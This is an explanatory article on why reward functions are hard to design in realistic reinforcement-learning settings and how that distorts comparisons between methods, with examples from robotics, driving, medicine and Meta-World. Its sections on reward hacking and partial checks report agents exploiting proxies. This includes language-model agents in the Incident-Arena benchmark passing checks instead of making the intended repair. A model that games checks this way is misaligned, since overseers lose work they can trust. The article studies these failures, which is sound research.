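# Evaluating reinforcement learning in realistic environments where the reward is hard to design

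## Rewards, task metrics and why the difference matters for evaluation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In chess, the rules determine the reward, which is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A robot that handles objects has no such rules, so an engineer has to write the reward or train a second program to produce it. This makes it harder to determine which of two learning methods works better, because the score at the end of training depends on the engineer's reward as well as the method, and their effects are often difficult to separate.

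### Basic terms

In one example task, a robot arm must lift a cube off a table and hold it at a marked height for two seconds. The program that controls the arm is the *agent*. Everything it acts on is the *environment*, which by convention includes the arm's own motors and joints. Time advances in steps, say ten per second. At each step the environment is in some *state*, and the agent picks an *action*, here a set of motor commands. The state includes the joint angles, the position of the cube, and the number of steps in a row the cube has spent at the mark. It includes that count because a state must contain everything about the past that matters for what comes next. Training produces a *policy*, which is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A *rollout* is one recorded attempt at the task by a policy. In this example, an attempt ends when the arm completes the two-second hold, or after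 100 steps if it never does.

The *reward function* gives the agent a number r at each step during training. The *return* adds these numbers up over an attempt, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 adds 0.68 to the return if it arrives at step 40 and 0.45 if it arrives at step 80, so the agent gets a higher return by earning the reward sooner. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the environment and in the policy's own choices.

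Many reward functions would fit the cube task. The obvious one is *sparse*, which means that it pays only at success:

sparse reward = 1 on the step that completes the two-second hold, and 0 on every other step

As a statement of the goal this is hard to fault. As a teacher it is nearly useless at the start, because an untrained arm moves more or less at random, will practically never hold a cube up for 20 steps in a row by luck, and so gets the same 0 for everything it tries. A *dense* reward also pays for progress on the way:

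dense reward = sparse reward + reach + lift + hold

Here "reach" is 0.1 × (1 − the distance from gripper to cube in metres), "lift" is 0.2 × (the cube's height ÷ the marked height), and "hold" is 1 on every step that the cube spends at the mark. The arm now gets feedback from its first movement. But someone had to choose the three terms and their sizes, and the task description gives no reason why a step of holding should count ten times as much as a step of reaching.

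### The reward and the task metric

After training, the designer wants to know how often the arm succeeds. If it succeeds in eight of ten attempts, its success rate is 0.8. Success rate is a *task metric*, the measure the designer uses to judge a trained policy. The agent never needs to see it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for methods that write and revise rewards automatically, separates the reward from the task metric in almost the same cube task. The reward is a sum of reaching, lifting and holding terms, and the task metric is the rate of successful two-second holds. A task metric can also leave things out, since an arm that jerks violently through every hold has the same success rate as one that moves smoothly.

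Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the distinction a formal shape. Their interest was in animals and evolution, so they called the designer's measure "fitness", and they asked which reward function leads a given learner to the highest fitness. This is the *reward design problem*. In the notation of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* it reads:

R∗ ∈ arg max E[F(A(R))], over all R in a set of candidate rewards

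In the formula, the learning procedure A trains a policy in the chosen environment using a candidate reward R, and the task metric F scores that policy. The expectation E averages the score over the randomness in training, and the best reward, R∗, is the candidate with the highest average. R∗ depends on A, so a different algorithm, or the same one with more training time, may have a different best reward.

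In experiments by Singh and colleagues, a simulated agent did best on the task metric when its reward also penalised something the metric did not measure. The agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness, the task metric, rose by one on every step that it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst. Fitness was highest when the reward for being both hungry and thirsty was 0.04 lower than the reward for being hungry alone. Some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough. A learner with unlimited time would presumably have worked out that drinking allowed it to eat. This agent had only 75,000 steps and a simple learning rule, and the thirst penalty reduced what it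 had to learn.

An *extrinsic* reward defines the task, as all the cube rewards above do. An *intrinsic* reward is one that the agent generates from its own learning process. The usual example is curiosity, where the agent gets a bonus for reaching states that it has seldom visited or predicts badly, and the bonus shrinks as those states become familiar. Singh and colleagues ran a second experiment that bears on this distinction. They put food in boxes but, in one condition, let it appear only in the second half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 rewards penalized the agent slightly less for being hungry next to a half-open box than for being hungry elsewhere. The agent spent the foodless half of its life learning to open boxes, which looks much like play, and was ready when the food arrived. Singh and colleagues concede that the line between extrinsic and intrinsic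 is hard to draw precisely, since an animal's rewards all arise inside the animal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that curiosity bonuses can change which policy is best unless somebody corrects for them, and that they may draw the agent towards noise. A robot arm with a curiosity bonus might learn to knock the cube about instead of holding it still.

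### Shaping, and how a bonus can change the best policy

*Reward shaping* means adding terms to a reward to speed up learning. The agent trains on the sum, but the designer still judges the agent by the original reward. The reach, lift and hold terms of the dense reward are shaping terms, and they look harmless.

Under that dense reward, a policy that never completes the task can score far higher than one that does. Suppose one policy brings the cube to the mark at step 21, holds it for 20 steps and finishes at step 40. A second policy also gets there at step 21 but lets the cube dip for one step after every 19, and repeats this until time runs out at step 100. Counting only the rewards for holding and for success, the first policy receives 20 + 1 = 21 and the second receives 4 × 19 = 76. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are about 16 and 43. Raising the success reward from 1 to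 100 puts the first policy ahead, with undiscounted totals of 120 and 76, but if the time limit is then doubled, the second policy receives 171. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on rewards that language models write, describes the general problem that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer attempts or a delayed ending.

In a classic case from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) explain the failure with a numerical example. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and a bonus meant to help adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the agent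 can gain 1 per round indefinitely by going forward and back, and has no reason to reach the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the remedy, which is to charge on the way back whatever the bonus paid on the way out. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, as a rough guess at how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′ the agent then receives, on top of the original reward,

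γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward still earns a net reward of 2, but a step back now earns −4, so the round trip totals −2, the same as without a bonus.

By the theorem, a policy is optimal with this addition exactly when it is optimal without it. The proof is that, in the discounted sum over an attempt of n steps, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the added terms sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The policy does not control Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. In an endless task with γ below 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. In a task that ends, the designer has to remove this term by setting the potential of every terminal state to zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes.

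The same method fixes the cube reward if we replace the three shaping terms with a potential for each state, equal to 0.05 for every consecutive step the cube has spent at the mark. With γ = 1 for simplicity, each further step of holding adds 0.05 to the total reward, and a dip after 19 steps subtracts the accumulated 0.95. The arm that dips ends with 0. The steady arm also loses its 0.95 when the attempt ends, but it receives 1 for success and finishes with 1. The sparse reward would give the same totals, but the arm now learns something from a hold of half a second.

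Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive factor, may make a worse policy optimal. An ad hoc bonus may do no harm in a particular environment, but nothing guarantees this in advance.

The guarantee covers only the best policy, which learning would reach if it ran to completion, and not how fast learning gets there. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) helps to explain why. It proves that, for the many algorithms that keep a table of estimates of how much return each action will bring, shaping with Φ has the same effect as starting the table at Φ. The potential is therefore a first guess, and a learner can take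 a long time to correct a bad one. Even a reasonable guess may not speed up learning much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only marginal gains in convergence speed over ordinary shaping on a simulated humanoid robot, although the potential-based terms tolerated changes of scale much better and so were easier to tune. The speed of learning matters for evaluation because experiments stop after a fixed amount of training, so the same algorithm can get quite different scores under two rewards that have the same best policy.

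### Reward hacking

The dipping arm and the circling bicycle are cases of *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly on the reward without doing what the designer wanted. This definition is enough for most purposes, but it has proved hard to formalise. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) distinguish a "true" reward that captures what the designer wants from a "proxy" on which the agent trains. They call the proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return on the true reward. They show that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, this condition holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, summarise the result as requiring the proxy to equal the true reward up to scaling. Under either description, almost every reward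 that an engineer would write is hackable in principle.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose defining reward hacking relative to a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking has occurred if training on that proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earns. In their traffic simulation, the true reward is low total commuting time and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate under a model of normal human driving, which is why a designer might choose speed. After an agent trained on speed alone, the correlation broke down and commuting times were worse than under the base policy. The definition usefully excludes rewards that never had anything to do with the goal and policies that are merely mediocre, both of which people might otherwise count as reward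 hacking.

The danger for anyone comparing methods is greatest when the training reward is also used as the score. Benchmark environments usually come with a hand-written reward function, the *reference reward*, and many papers report it as the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example from HumanoidBench, a suite of tasks for a simulated humanoid. On its walking and crawling tasks, hand-scripted policies that hopped along facing backwards or rocked in place earned about as much reference reward as the high-scoring trained policies, which earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward. An algorithm that found such tricks faster than other algorithms would rank above them.

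### The evaluation problem

Suppose a paper reports that one algorithm lifts a cube in 80 per cent of attempts and another in 60 per cent. That result depends on the algorithms, the reward they trained with, and the effort somebody spent tuning that reward, perhaps using one of the two algorithms. Most papers vary only the algorithm. Bahrpeyma observes that much of the work on exploration, planning and optimisation leaves the task reward fixed, and asks for comparable tuning budgets because a comparison may otherwise measure unequal search effort. Researchers have proposed five ways to compare methods. The first is to give every algorithm the same reward, so that any difference in the score comes from the algorithm. The second treats the reward as part of the method, lets each method find its own (increasingly with a language model writing it), and counts the search as part of the training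 budget. The third has people judge the behaviour, because its proponents distrust written measures for this purpose. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes the fourth, which is to compare the reward functions themselves without training a policy. The fifth, for tasks that leave a result that can be inspected, is to have a program, or a model with a written rubric, decide whether each attempt succeeded.

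## Which realistic environments lack an adequate reward

For a reward to be adequate, a computer must be able to calculate it during training, a learner must be able to make progress with it in the time available, and the policy that maximises it must be one the designer wants. The win-or-lose reward of chess meets all three conditions. Realistic environments tend to lack such a reward for one of five reasons: the agent cannot sense success, success is too rare to learn from, several aims conflict, success is a matter of judgement, or the available check covers only part of the task. Some environments have several of these problems. The reason matters for evaluation because it determines which substitute researchers use, and each substitute distorts comparisons differently.

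### When a robot cannot sense success

A simulator stores the cube's position, so a reward function can look up the cube's height. A physical robot has only camera images and its own joint angles, neither of which gives the height directly. Laboratories used to get around this with extra equipment. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu et al., 2020) mentions motion-capture systems, a sensor attached to a door, and a second robot that picked up fallen balls. With this approach, every new task needs new equipment, which a robot in someone's kitchen would not have.

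In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm using photographs. A person supplied 80 images of the finished task, such as a mug standing on a coaster. A classifier, a network that estimates the probability that an image shows success, learned to tell these from images of the robot's own attempts, and its output served as the reward. Policies quickly learn to produce images that fool such a classifier, so a person regularly labeled the recent image that the classifier rated highest as a success or a failure. Labeling the top-rated image is efficient because the policy learns to produce whatever the classifier rates highly, so the harmful errors are *false positives*, meaning failures that the classifier accepts. Pushing the mug took 25 of these labels and about 90 minutes of robot time. Putting a book on a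 shelf took 75 labels and three hours, and draping a cloth over a box took 50 labels and four hours.

The trained policies succeeded in all ten test attempts on each task, while policies trained on a fixed classifier never succeeded. Ten attempts is a small sample, since a policy that works three times in four would succeed in all ten in about one in 18 such tests. The cloth task shows why the reward had to depend on the image. When the team wrote a reward by hand from the position of the arm, the arm moved in a straight line to the right place and left the cloth undraped. Researchers now often replace the classifier for a single task with a general *reward model*, a network that is trained on many tasks and scores video of an attempt.

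With any of these substitutes, researchers can no longer use the training reward as a score. Each classifier learns partly from the attempts of the policy it is training, so two methods end up with different rewards. Even a correct reward can mislead if nobody puts the objects back between attempts. Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated three-fingered hand to move an object to a set position. During training the object stayed close to the goal and the reward looked good, but the same policies did very badly in tests that started with the object somewhere else. Somebody therefore has to set up fresh attempts and count the successes, which keeps the number of attempts small. On the mug task, the full method of Singh, Yang and colleagues succeeded 100 per cent of the time and a simpler version 60 per cent, a difference of four attempts.

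### When success is too rare to learn from

Sometimes an agent learns nothing even when the computer can detect success perfectly. In a simulated task from the same 2019 paper, an arm had to use camera images to open a cabinet door by 45 degrees. The simulator tracked the door's angle, so it could supply a correct sparse reward. Singh, Yang and colleagues trained the agent on this reward with five random seeds, and four runs failed completely. Training with the learned classifier and occasional questions reached nearly 100 per cent success on every seed.

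An approximate reward thus did better than an exact one, probably because the classifier's estimate rises gradually as the door opens and so works like a dense reward. The classifier also started with ten images of the goal, which the sparse reward did not provide, so the comparison was uneven.

If nearly every run scores zero, the experiment cannot rank the methods, and a single success may only mean that one run happened to reach the goal early. Researchers usually respond by adding shaping terms, but their results then depend on how well those terms suit each method. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) measured this in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, by training cards with the standard algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on two rewards. The shaped reward, from an earlier system called Roach, adds up terms for how close the car is to an ideal speed, position and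 orientation, which hand-written rules calculate. The simple one rewards the share of the route completed, gives less during minor offences such as speeding, and ends the attempt at a collision. It contains no hints about how to drive, though it is not strictly sparse.

The result depended on the *mini-batch size*, the number of recorded steps the algorithm uses for each update of the policy. The task metric is CARLA's driving score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions.

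| Reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped (Roach) | 34 | 2 |
| Simple (route completion) | 21 | 38 |

Driving seemed to need a shaped reward at the smaller size but not at the larger one, so a team that tried only one size would have reached a conclusion that the other contradicts. At the larger size, many cars stood still under the shaped reward because a stationary car already receives the reward terms for position and orientation.

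The shaped reward also had a loophole similar to the one in the example of the arm that let its cube dip. The ideal speed at a red light is zero, so a waiting car gets the maximum speed reward at every step. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and some policies learned to stay put during the green and wait for the next red. Jaeger and colleagues closed this loophole by making the total reward finite, since a car can complete at most 100 per cent of its route.

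### When aims conflict and nobody has agreed the weights

A driver wants to arrive soon, avoid collisions, obey the law and keep the passengers comfortable, and other road users have interests too. A reward function usually has to combine all of these into one number, so its designer must choose weights, for example by deciding how many minutes saved would justify a small risk of a collision. No set of weights is generally accepted. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists studies in the CARLA simulator whose reward functions penalise jerky motion, lane crossings or coming too close to a pedestrian, and others whose reward functions give a small bonus for every step without a collision.

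In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight sanity checks to the rewards in 19 published papers. Four checks identify definite faults: unsafe shaping, a preference for the worse of two trips, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes that a policy can learn. The other four warn of missing aims, double-counted aims, trial-and-error tuning, and incomplete task descriptions. At least 13 of the papers used shaping, and one of these penalised lane changes, although changing lanes is sometimes the safest way to avoid a pedestrian.

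For nine of the papers, Knox and colleagues could calculate the return of two imaginary trips, one in which the car stays parked and one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway. Seven of the nine rewards gave the trip with the crash the higher return.

It is easy to write such a reward by accident. Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points, spread evenly over the distance, and a collision costs 10. A crash halfway then earns 50 − 10 = 40, and staying parked earns 0. Raising the cost of a collision to 150 puts the parked car ahead, because the crash now earns −100. To see how much risk the reward still tolerates, Knox and colleagues look for the probability p of completing the trip at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

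G(parked) = p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

In the example this is 0 = 100p − 100(1 − p), so p is 0.5. The reward is indifferent between a parked car and one that crashes on every second trip, or once every 15 kilometres. By this measure, none of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.)

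The example would need a much larger penalty, about a million points, to require 100,000 kilometres per collision. An untrained agent that crashes constantly would then learn never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty gradually during training or starting from a policy that can already drive.

They found that all eight teams that described their reward design had adjusted the reward by trial and error until their algorithm drove acceptably. This matters most when comparing algorithms, because a reward tuned this way tends to favour the algorithm used for the tuning and put other algorithms later trained on it at a disadvantage.

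*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating a driving reward. The only approach it found was manual, using these eight checks, and some of them are impractical to carry out by hand in complex traffic. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) used the components of a benchmark's own score as the training reward. Training on the safety components alone led to a score of 72.0, adding progress raised it to 82.4, and adding comfort raised it to 85.3. Some of that gain follows from the definition of the score, which includes progress and comfort. In *Driving is a Game* (2025), changing the weights of the reward terms had only a minor effect on a driving planner, but removing whole terms did noticeable harm. That planner chooses among 128 proposed manoeuvres, so a poor weight probably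 does less damage than it would in a policy that learns from scratch.

Two papers from 2026 try to avoid hand-picked weights. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) ranks the aims by priority instead of adding them up. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, infer the weights by asking a person to choose between pairs of made-up trips. If she would pay $5 to save ten minutes but not $10, she values the ten minutes at somewhere between $5 and $10, and the next question can halve that range. With more aims, each answer still rules out some of the remaining possible weights. The resulting weights depend on who answers, since a passenger and a pedestrian might choose differently, and the procedure does not determine which of them to ask.

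Medical treatment has the same difficulty, and researchers cannot ethically test a reward by trying the resulting policy on patients. Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, in *Reward the Reward Designer*, call reward engineering the bottleneck for this kind of clinical work, since healthcare lacks the natural reward that games have. Designers mostly set the weights by hand. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* gives a reward of 15 if a patient has no kidney injury within three days of surgery and −15 otherwise, and subtracts 1.75 for each step at low blood pressure. Ignoring discounting, an operation with 18 such steps and no kidney injury scores −16.5, which is worse than a kidney injury with no low pressure. In *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury*, survival adds 50, death subtracts 50, and each point of increase in a standard organ-failure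 score subtracts 0.3. That score runs from 0 to 24, so its entire range is worth only 7.2, far less than survival. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, criticize this imbalance and describe the choice of weights in the field as largely ad hoc. They also found that a published reward for ventilator settings gave too little feedback to train on their own group of patients.

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the standard test case. The agent learns from hospital records what doses of fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure to give. In *Position*, a critique of this research, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained four reinforcement learning algorithms on three rewards. One reward depended only on survival, one added an organ-failure score and a blood test, and one used an early-warning score based on vital signs. Across nine evaluation measures, deep Q-networks came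 first most often with the early-warning reward, while conservative Q-learning, a more cautious variant, did so with the survival reward. With the organ-failure reward, all four algorithms did worse than a supervised model that predicted what the doctors would do.

The evaluation measures are also weak. Researchers cannot run the policy, so they estimate its return from data on past patients, giving more weight to those whose doctors happened to act as the policy would have. By one such estimate, choosing doses at random scored better than the doctors did (−3.84 versus −4.39). Luo and colleagues take results of this kind as a sign that the estimates are unreliable.

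In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) kept the algorithm fixed and varied the reward. They regard directly comparing returns under different rewards as ill-posed, so they examined separate outcomes and tested whether patients fared worse the further their doctors had departed from each policy. Their new reward, learned from hospital discharge summaries, did about as well as the usual ones on deaths and had the strongest association with days free of organ support. These results are correlations, and a reward learned from descriptions of recovery could be expected to do well on measures of recovery.

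Energy control is a simpler case of conflicting aims. Suppose one heating controller uses 20 kilowatt-hours a day and leaves a room one degree too cold for three hours, while another uses 26 and keeps the room warm throughout. The first is better only if avoiding a degree-hour of cold is worth less than two kilowatt-hours. Reporting energy and comfort separately, as Tan and colleagues did with their outcomes, avoids choosing an arbitrary weight. But the researcher then can't determine which method is better overall unless one is better on every count.

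### When success is a matter of judgement

For some tasks, success means that people think the result is good. If the task is to build a Minecraft house in the style of the surrounding village, a program can count the blocks and check for a door, but nobody has a formula for whether the house matches that style.

In the sepsis study, Tan and colleagues wanted a numerical rating of how well a patient's illness had gone, which involves more than whether the patient survived. They had a language model read each discharge summary and rate it from 1 to 5, where 3 means survival with severe unresolved complications and 5 means a good recovery. Three clinicians independently rated 150 of the summaries. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.910 between the model and the clinicians and 0.917 among the clinicians.

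That agreement is impressive, but the scale makes it easier to reach. Patients who died can only be rated 1 or 2, and survivors only 3 to 5, so much of the rating follows from a recorded fact. There is no comparable fact for the village house, and two sensible judges may disagree about it. A comparison of methods then depends partly on who did the judging. People also cannot rate the millions of attempts that training may need, so the agent has to learn from a model of their judgement, and one method may beat another because it is better at getting high ratings from that model.

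### When a check covers only part of the task

Software and office work often come with automated checks. Tests can confirm that code returns the right answers, and a script can confirm that a spreadsheet's total is correct. These checks don't show whether a colleague could maintain the code or follow the spreadsheet. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which language-model agents repair faults in computer systems, reports that some agents tried to pass the checks instead of making the intended repair. Some deliberately chose a temporary recovery over a lasting fix.

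*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) trained policies to decide each month whether a simulated cancer patient should receive a drug or take a break from it. The task metric is the time until the disease counts as having progressed. Under one definition from earlier work, tumour growth counts only if it happens during treatment. With that definition, a rule that withheld the drug whenever it was allowed to reached 53.79 months. All three policies trained under the same definition also reached 53.79, and an established clinical rule reached 52.60. The metric therefore scored a rule that avoids treatment as highly as the trained policies, and higher than the clinical rule.

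When a check covers only part of a task, a researcher cannot tell whether a higher score comes from doing the task better or from exploiting what the check leaves out. More training can make this worse, because the agent becomes more likely to find something the check misses.

| Environment | What a researcher can measure | What is missing | Usual substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robot with cameras | Images, joint angles | A signal that the task is complete | A classifier or reward model trained on images or video |
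| Task with very rare success, such as opening a door from images | Success at the end | Feedback before the first success | Shaping terms |
| Driving | Distance, speed, collisions, jerk | Agreed weights | A weighted sum, tuned by trial and error |
| Medical treatment | Survival, vital signs, organ-failure scores | Agreed weights, and a way to try policies out | Survival plus a clinical risk score, with returns estimated from records |
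| Heating and other energy control | Energy use, cost, temperature | An agreed price for discomfort | A weighted sum of cost and discomfort |
| Building and design | Materials used, required parts | A formula for quality | Human ratings, or a model of them |
| Software and office work | Test results, contents of files | A check on everything the tests omit | Test suites and written rubrics |

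## Keeping the reward fixed so that only the algorithm varies

The first of the five ways to compare methods is to give every algorithm the same reward. This is simple and takes little work, because somebody writes the reward once and later teams download it. Anyone can repeat the experiment, and if the reward has a version number, researchers can compare results published years apart. A shared reward also keeps teams from revising the reward until their own method wins.

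*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) gives another argument for using the classic Atari video games. Professional designers wrote the games' scoring rules for people to enjoy, so no reinforcement learning researcher could have tailored them to a particular algorithm, even by accident.

All of this assumes that the methods really get the same reward and that there are enough training runs to tell them apart.

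### The standard protocol and its statistics

Luck has a large effect on training. A *random seed* is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and it determines the policy's initial settings, the starting positions of objects and the agent's exploratory actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Peter Henderson and colleagues changed only the seed between runs of the same algorithm and got learning curves that did not overlap. Researchers therefore train each method with several seeds and report an average with a confidence interval.

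The usual average is the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the best quarter and the worst quarter of the runs. With nine runs, as in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), it drops the two best and the two worst. Suppose nine runs of the cube task end with success rates of 0.10, 0.60, 0.65, 0.66, 0.68, 0.70, 0.71, 0.74 and 0.98. The ordinary mean is 0.65 and the interquartile mean is 0.68. If the worst run had reached 0.55 instead of 0.10, the ordinary mean would rise to 0.70 and the interquartile mean would stay the same. The drawback of this stability is that a method that fails outright in two of nine runs can score as well as one that never fails.

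The confidence interval is calculated with the *bootstrap*. The computer draws nine runs at random from the nine, allowing repeats, and calculates their interquartile mean. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. If there are several tasks, it draws separately within each one. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues proposed using the interquartile mean with these intervals in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), and warned that the intervals are too narrow with three runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap as the default, although it needs more runs than the older Student's t interval.

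Comparing two averages without a confidence interval is close to worthless. One of two equally good methods will nearly always have the higher average, so a change that does nothing will look like an improvement about half the time. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar error rate with five runs per game on a popular Atari benchmark. When they accounted for the uncertainty, several well-known improvements vanished or reversed.

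The number of seeds a comparison needs depends on how much the runs vary and how small a difference matters. For a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the number per method is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, σ is about 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 points then takes 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. Hardly anyone runs 99 seeds, and many published gains are about that small.

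*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports the same comparison with 3 seeds and with 20. With 3 seeds, the methods' confidence intervals overlapped for most of training, so their ranking was unclear. On average, the interval was about four times as wide with two seeds as with five. But on two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, which produced a narrow interval that the next 17 runs contradicted.

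Pairing can make better use of a limited number of runs. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) describes a design in which two methods train with the same seed, so that they face the same random events, and the researcher analyses the difference within each pair. Papers that make many comparisons need a stricter significance threshold, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Among 20 comparisons of equally good methods at the 5 per cent level, one on average will be a false alarm.

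### Meta-World: two rewards under one name

None of these statistics help if the methods trained on different rewards. This happened with Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg. In MT10, one policy must learn ten of the tasks at once, and in MT50 it must learn all 50. The task metric is the success rate averaged over the tasks.

Meta-World's developers first wrote a dense reward for picking up and placing an object, then adapted it to the other tasks by removing steps. On the original task, this reward reached about 1,200 per step at success. They later overwrote these rewards with a new set that gives at most 10 per step on every task. They did not document the change, and papers kept comparing their scores with older scores.

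Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo (2023), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Orthogonal Experts*, introduced MOORE, a method in which several networks each encode the situation and a mathematical constraint keeps their outputs different from one another. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Soft Modularization*, had earlier split the policy into modules and had a second network decide how much each task uses each module. Hendawy and colleagues reported 88.7 per cent on MT10 for MOORE and 71.8 per cent for Soft Modularization, but they copied the scores of competing methods from an earlier paper instead of running those methods again.

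In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) trained their own implementations on both sets of rewards, with ten seeds and 50 test attempts per task.

| Method | Published MT10 score | Rerun, old reward | Rerun, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 (old reward) | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| MOORE | 88.7 (new reward) | 61.4 | 83.2 |
| PaCo | 85.4 or 71.6 (new reward) | 26.2 | 73.6 |

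According to McLean and colleagues, the published score for Soft Modularization was obtained with the old reward and the score for MOORE with the new one. The reruns fit this, since each published score is much closer to the method's rerun on that reward than to its rerun on the other. MOORE's lead of 16.9 points therefore came from comparing scores across two rewards. When both methods use the same reward, Soft Modularization leads by 10 points on the old one and by 1.7 on the new one. Ten seeds are too few to confirm a difference of 1.7 points. That would take about 136 seeds per method if runs varied as much as in *What Broke & Why*, so the two methods are best regarded as level on the new reward.

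The paper's two tables list different published scores for PaCo, which builds each task's policy from a shared pool of parameters. They also give MOORE two different scores on MT50 with the new reward, 65.3 and 72.0. Soft Modularization scored 65.8 in the same setting, so MOORE could be level with it or clearly ahead.

Mixed-up versions don't explain every discrepancy either. McLean and colleagues got 70.5 on MT10 for another method, PCGrad, compared with a published 90. They suspect that the original experiment used an early release of Meta-World that no longer exists. *Projected Task-Specific Layers for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2023) could not reproduce a third method's scores using that method's code and settings and the same version of the benchmark, even after averaging over 10 or 20 seeds.

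Every method in the table did better on the new reward, with gains ranging from 13.5 points for Soft Modularization to 47.4 for PaCo. McLean and colleagues explain the improvement through the *value function*, a network that estimates how much return each action will bring. All three methods train one by minimizing its squared error, called the *loss*. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that collects 1,200 at every step has a return of about 120,000, and one that collects 10 has a return of about 1,000. An estimate that is 1 per cent off adds 1.44 million to the loss in the first case and 100 in the second. When a single network serves ten tasks with very different reward scales, the tasks with the largest rewards dominate its training and it learns the others less well.

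As evidence, they trained a simpler method on both rewards and found a much lower loss and a higher success rate with the new one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because smaller rewards produce a smaller loss even if the estimates are no better, and the new rewards differ from the old in content as well as scale. Training on the old rewards, rescaled to a common range, would be a better test.

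McLean and colleagues also tested *meta-learning*, in which an agent practises on some tasks to learn new ones quickly. One method, MAML, did about equally well with either reward. It compares each action's result with a baseline, which it refits to the latest attempts at every update using a simple formula, so the numbers it learns from stay small whatever the scale of the reward. The other method, RL², uses the same kind of baseline but did much worse with the old reward, probably because its policy also takes the raw reward as an input.

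Their release of Meta-World keeps both sets of rewards and lets the user choose. They ask researchers to report which version they used and to run competing methods themselves.

### Defects that change the reward inside one experiment

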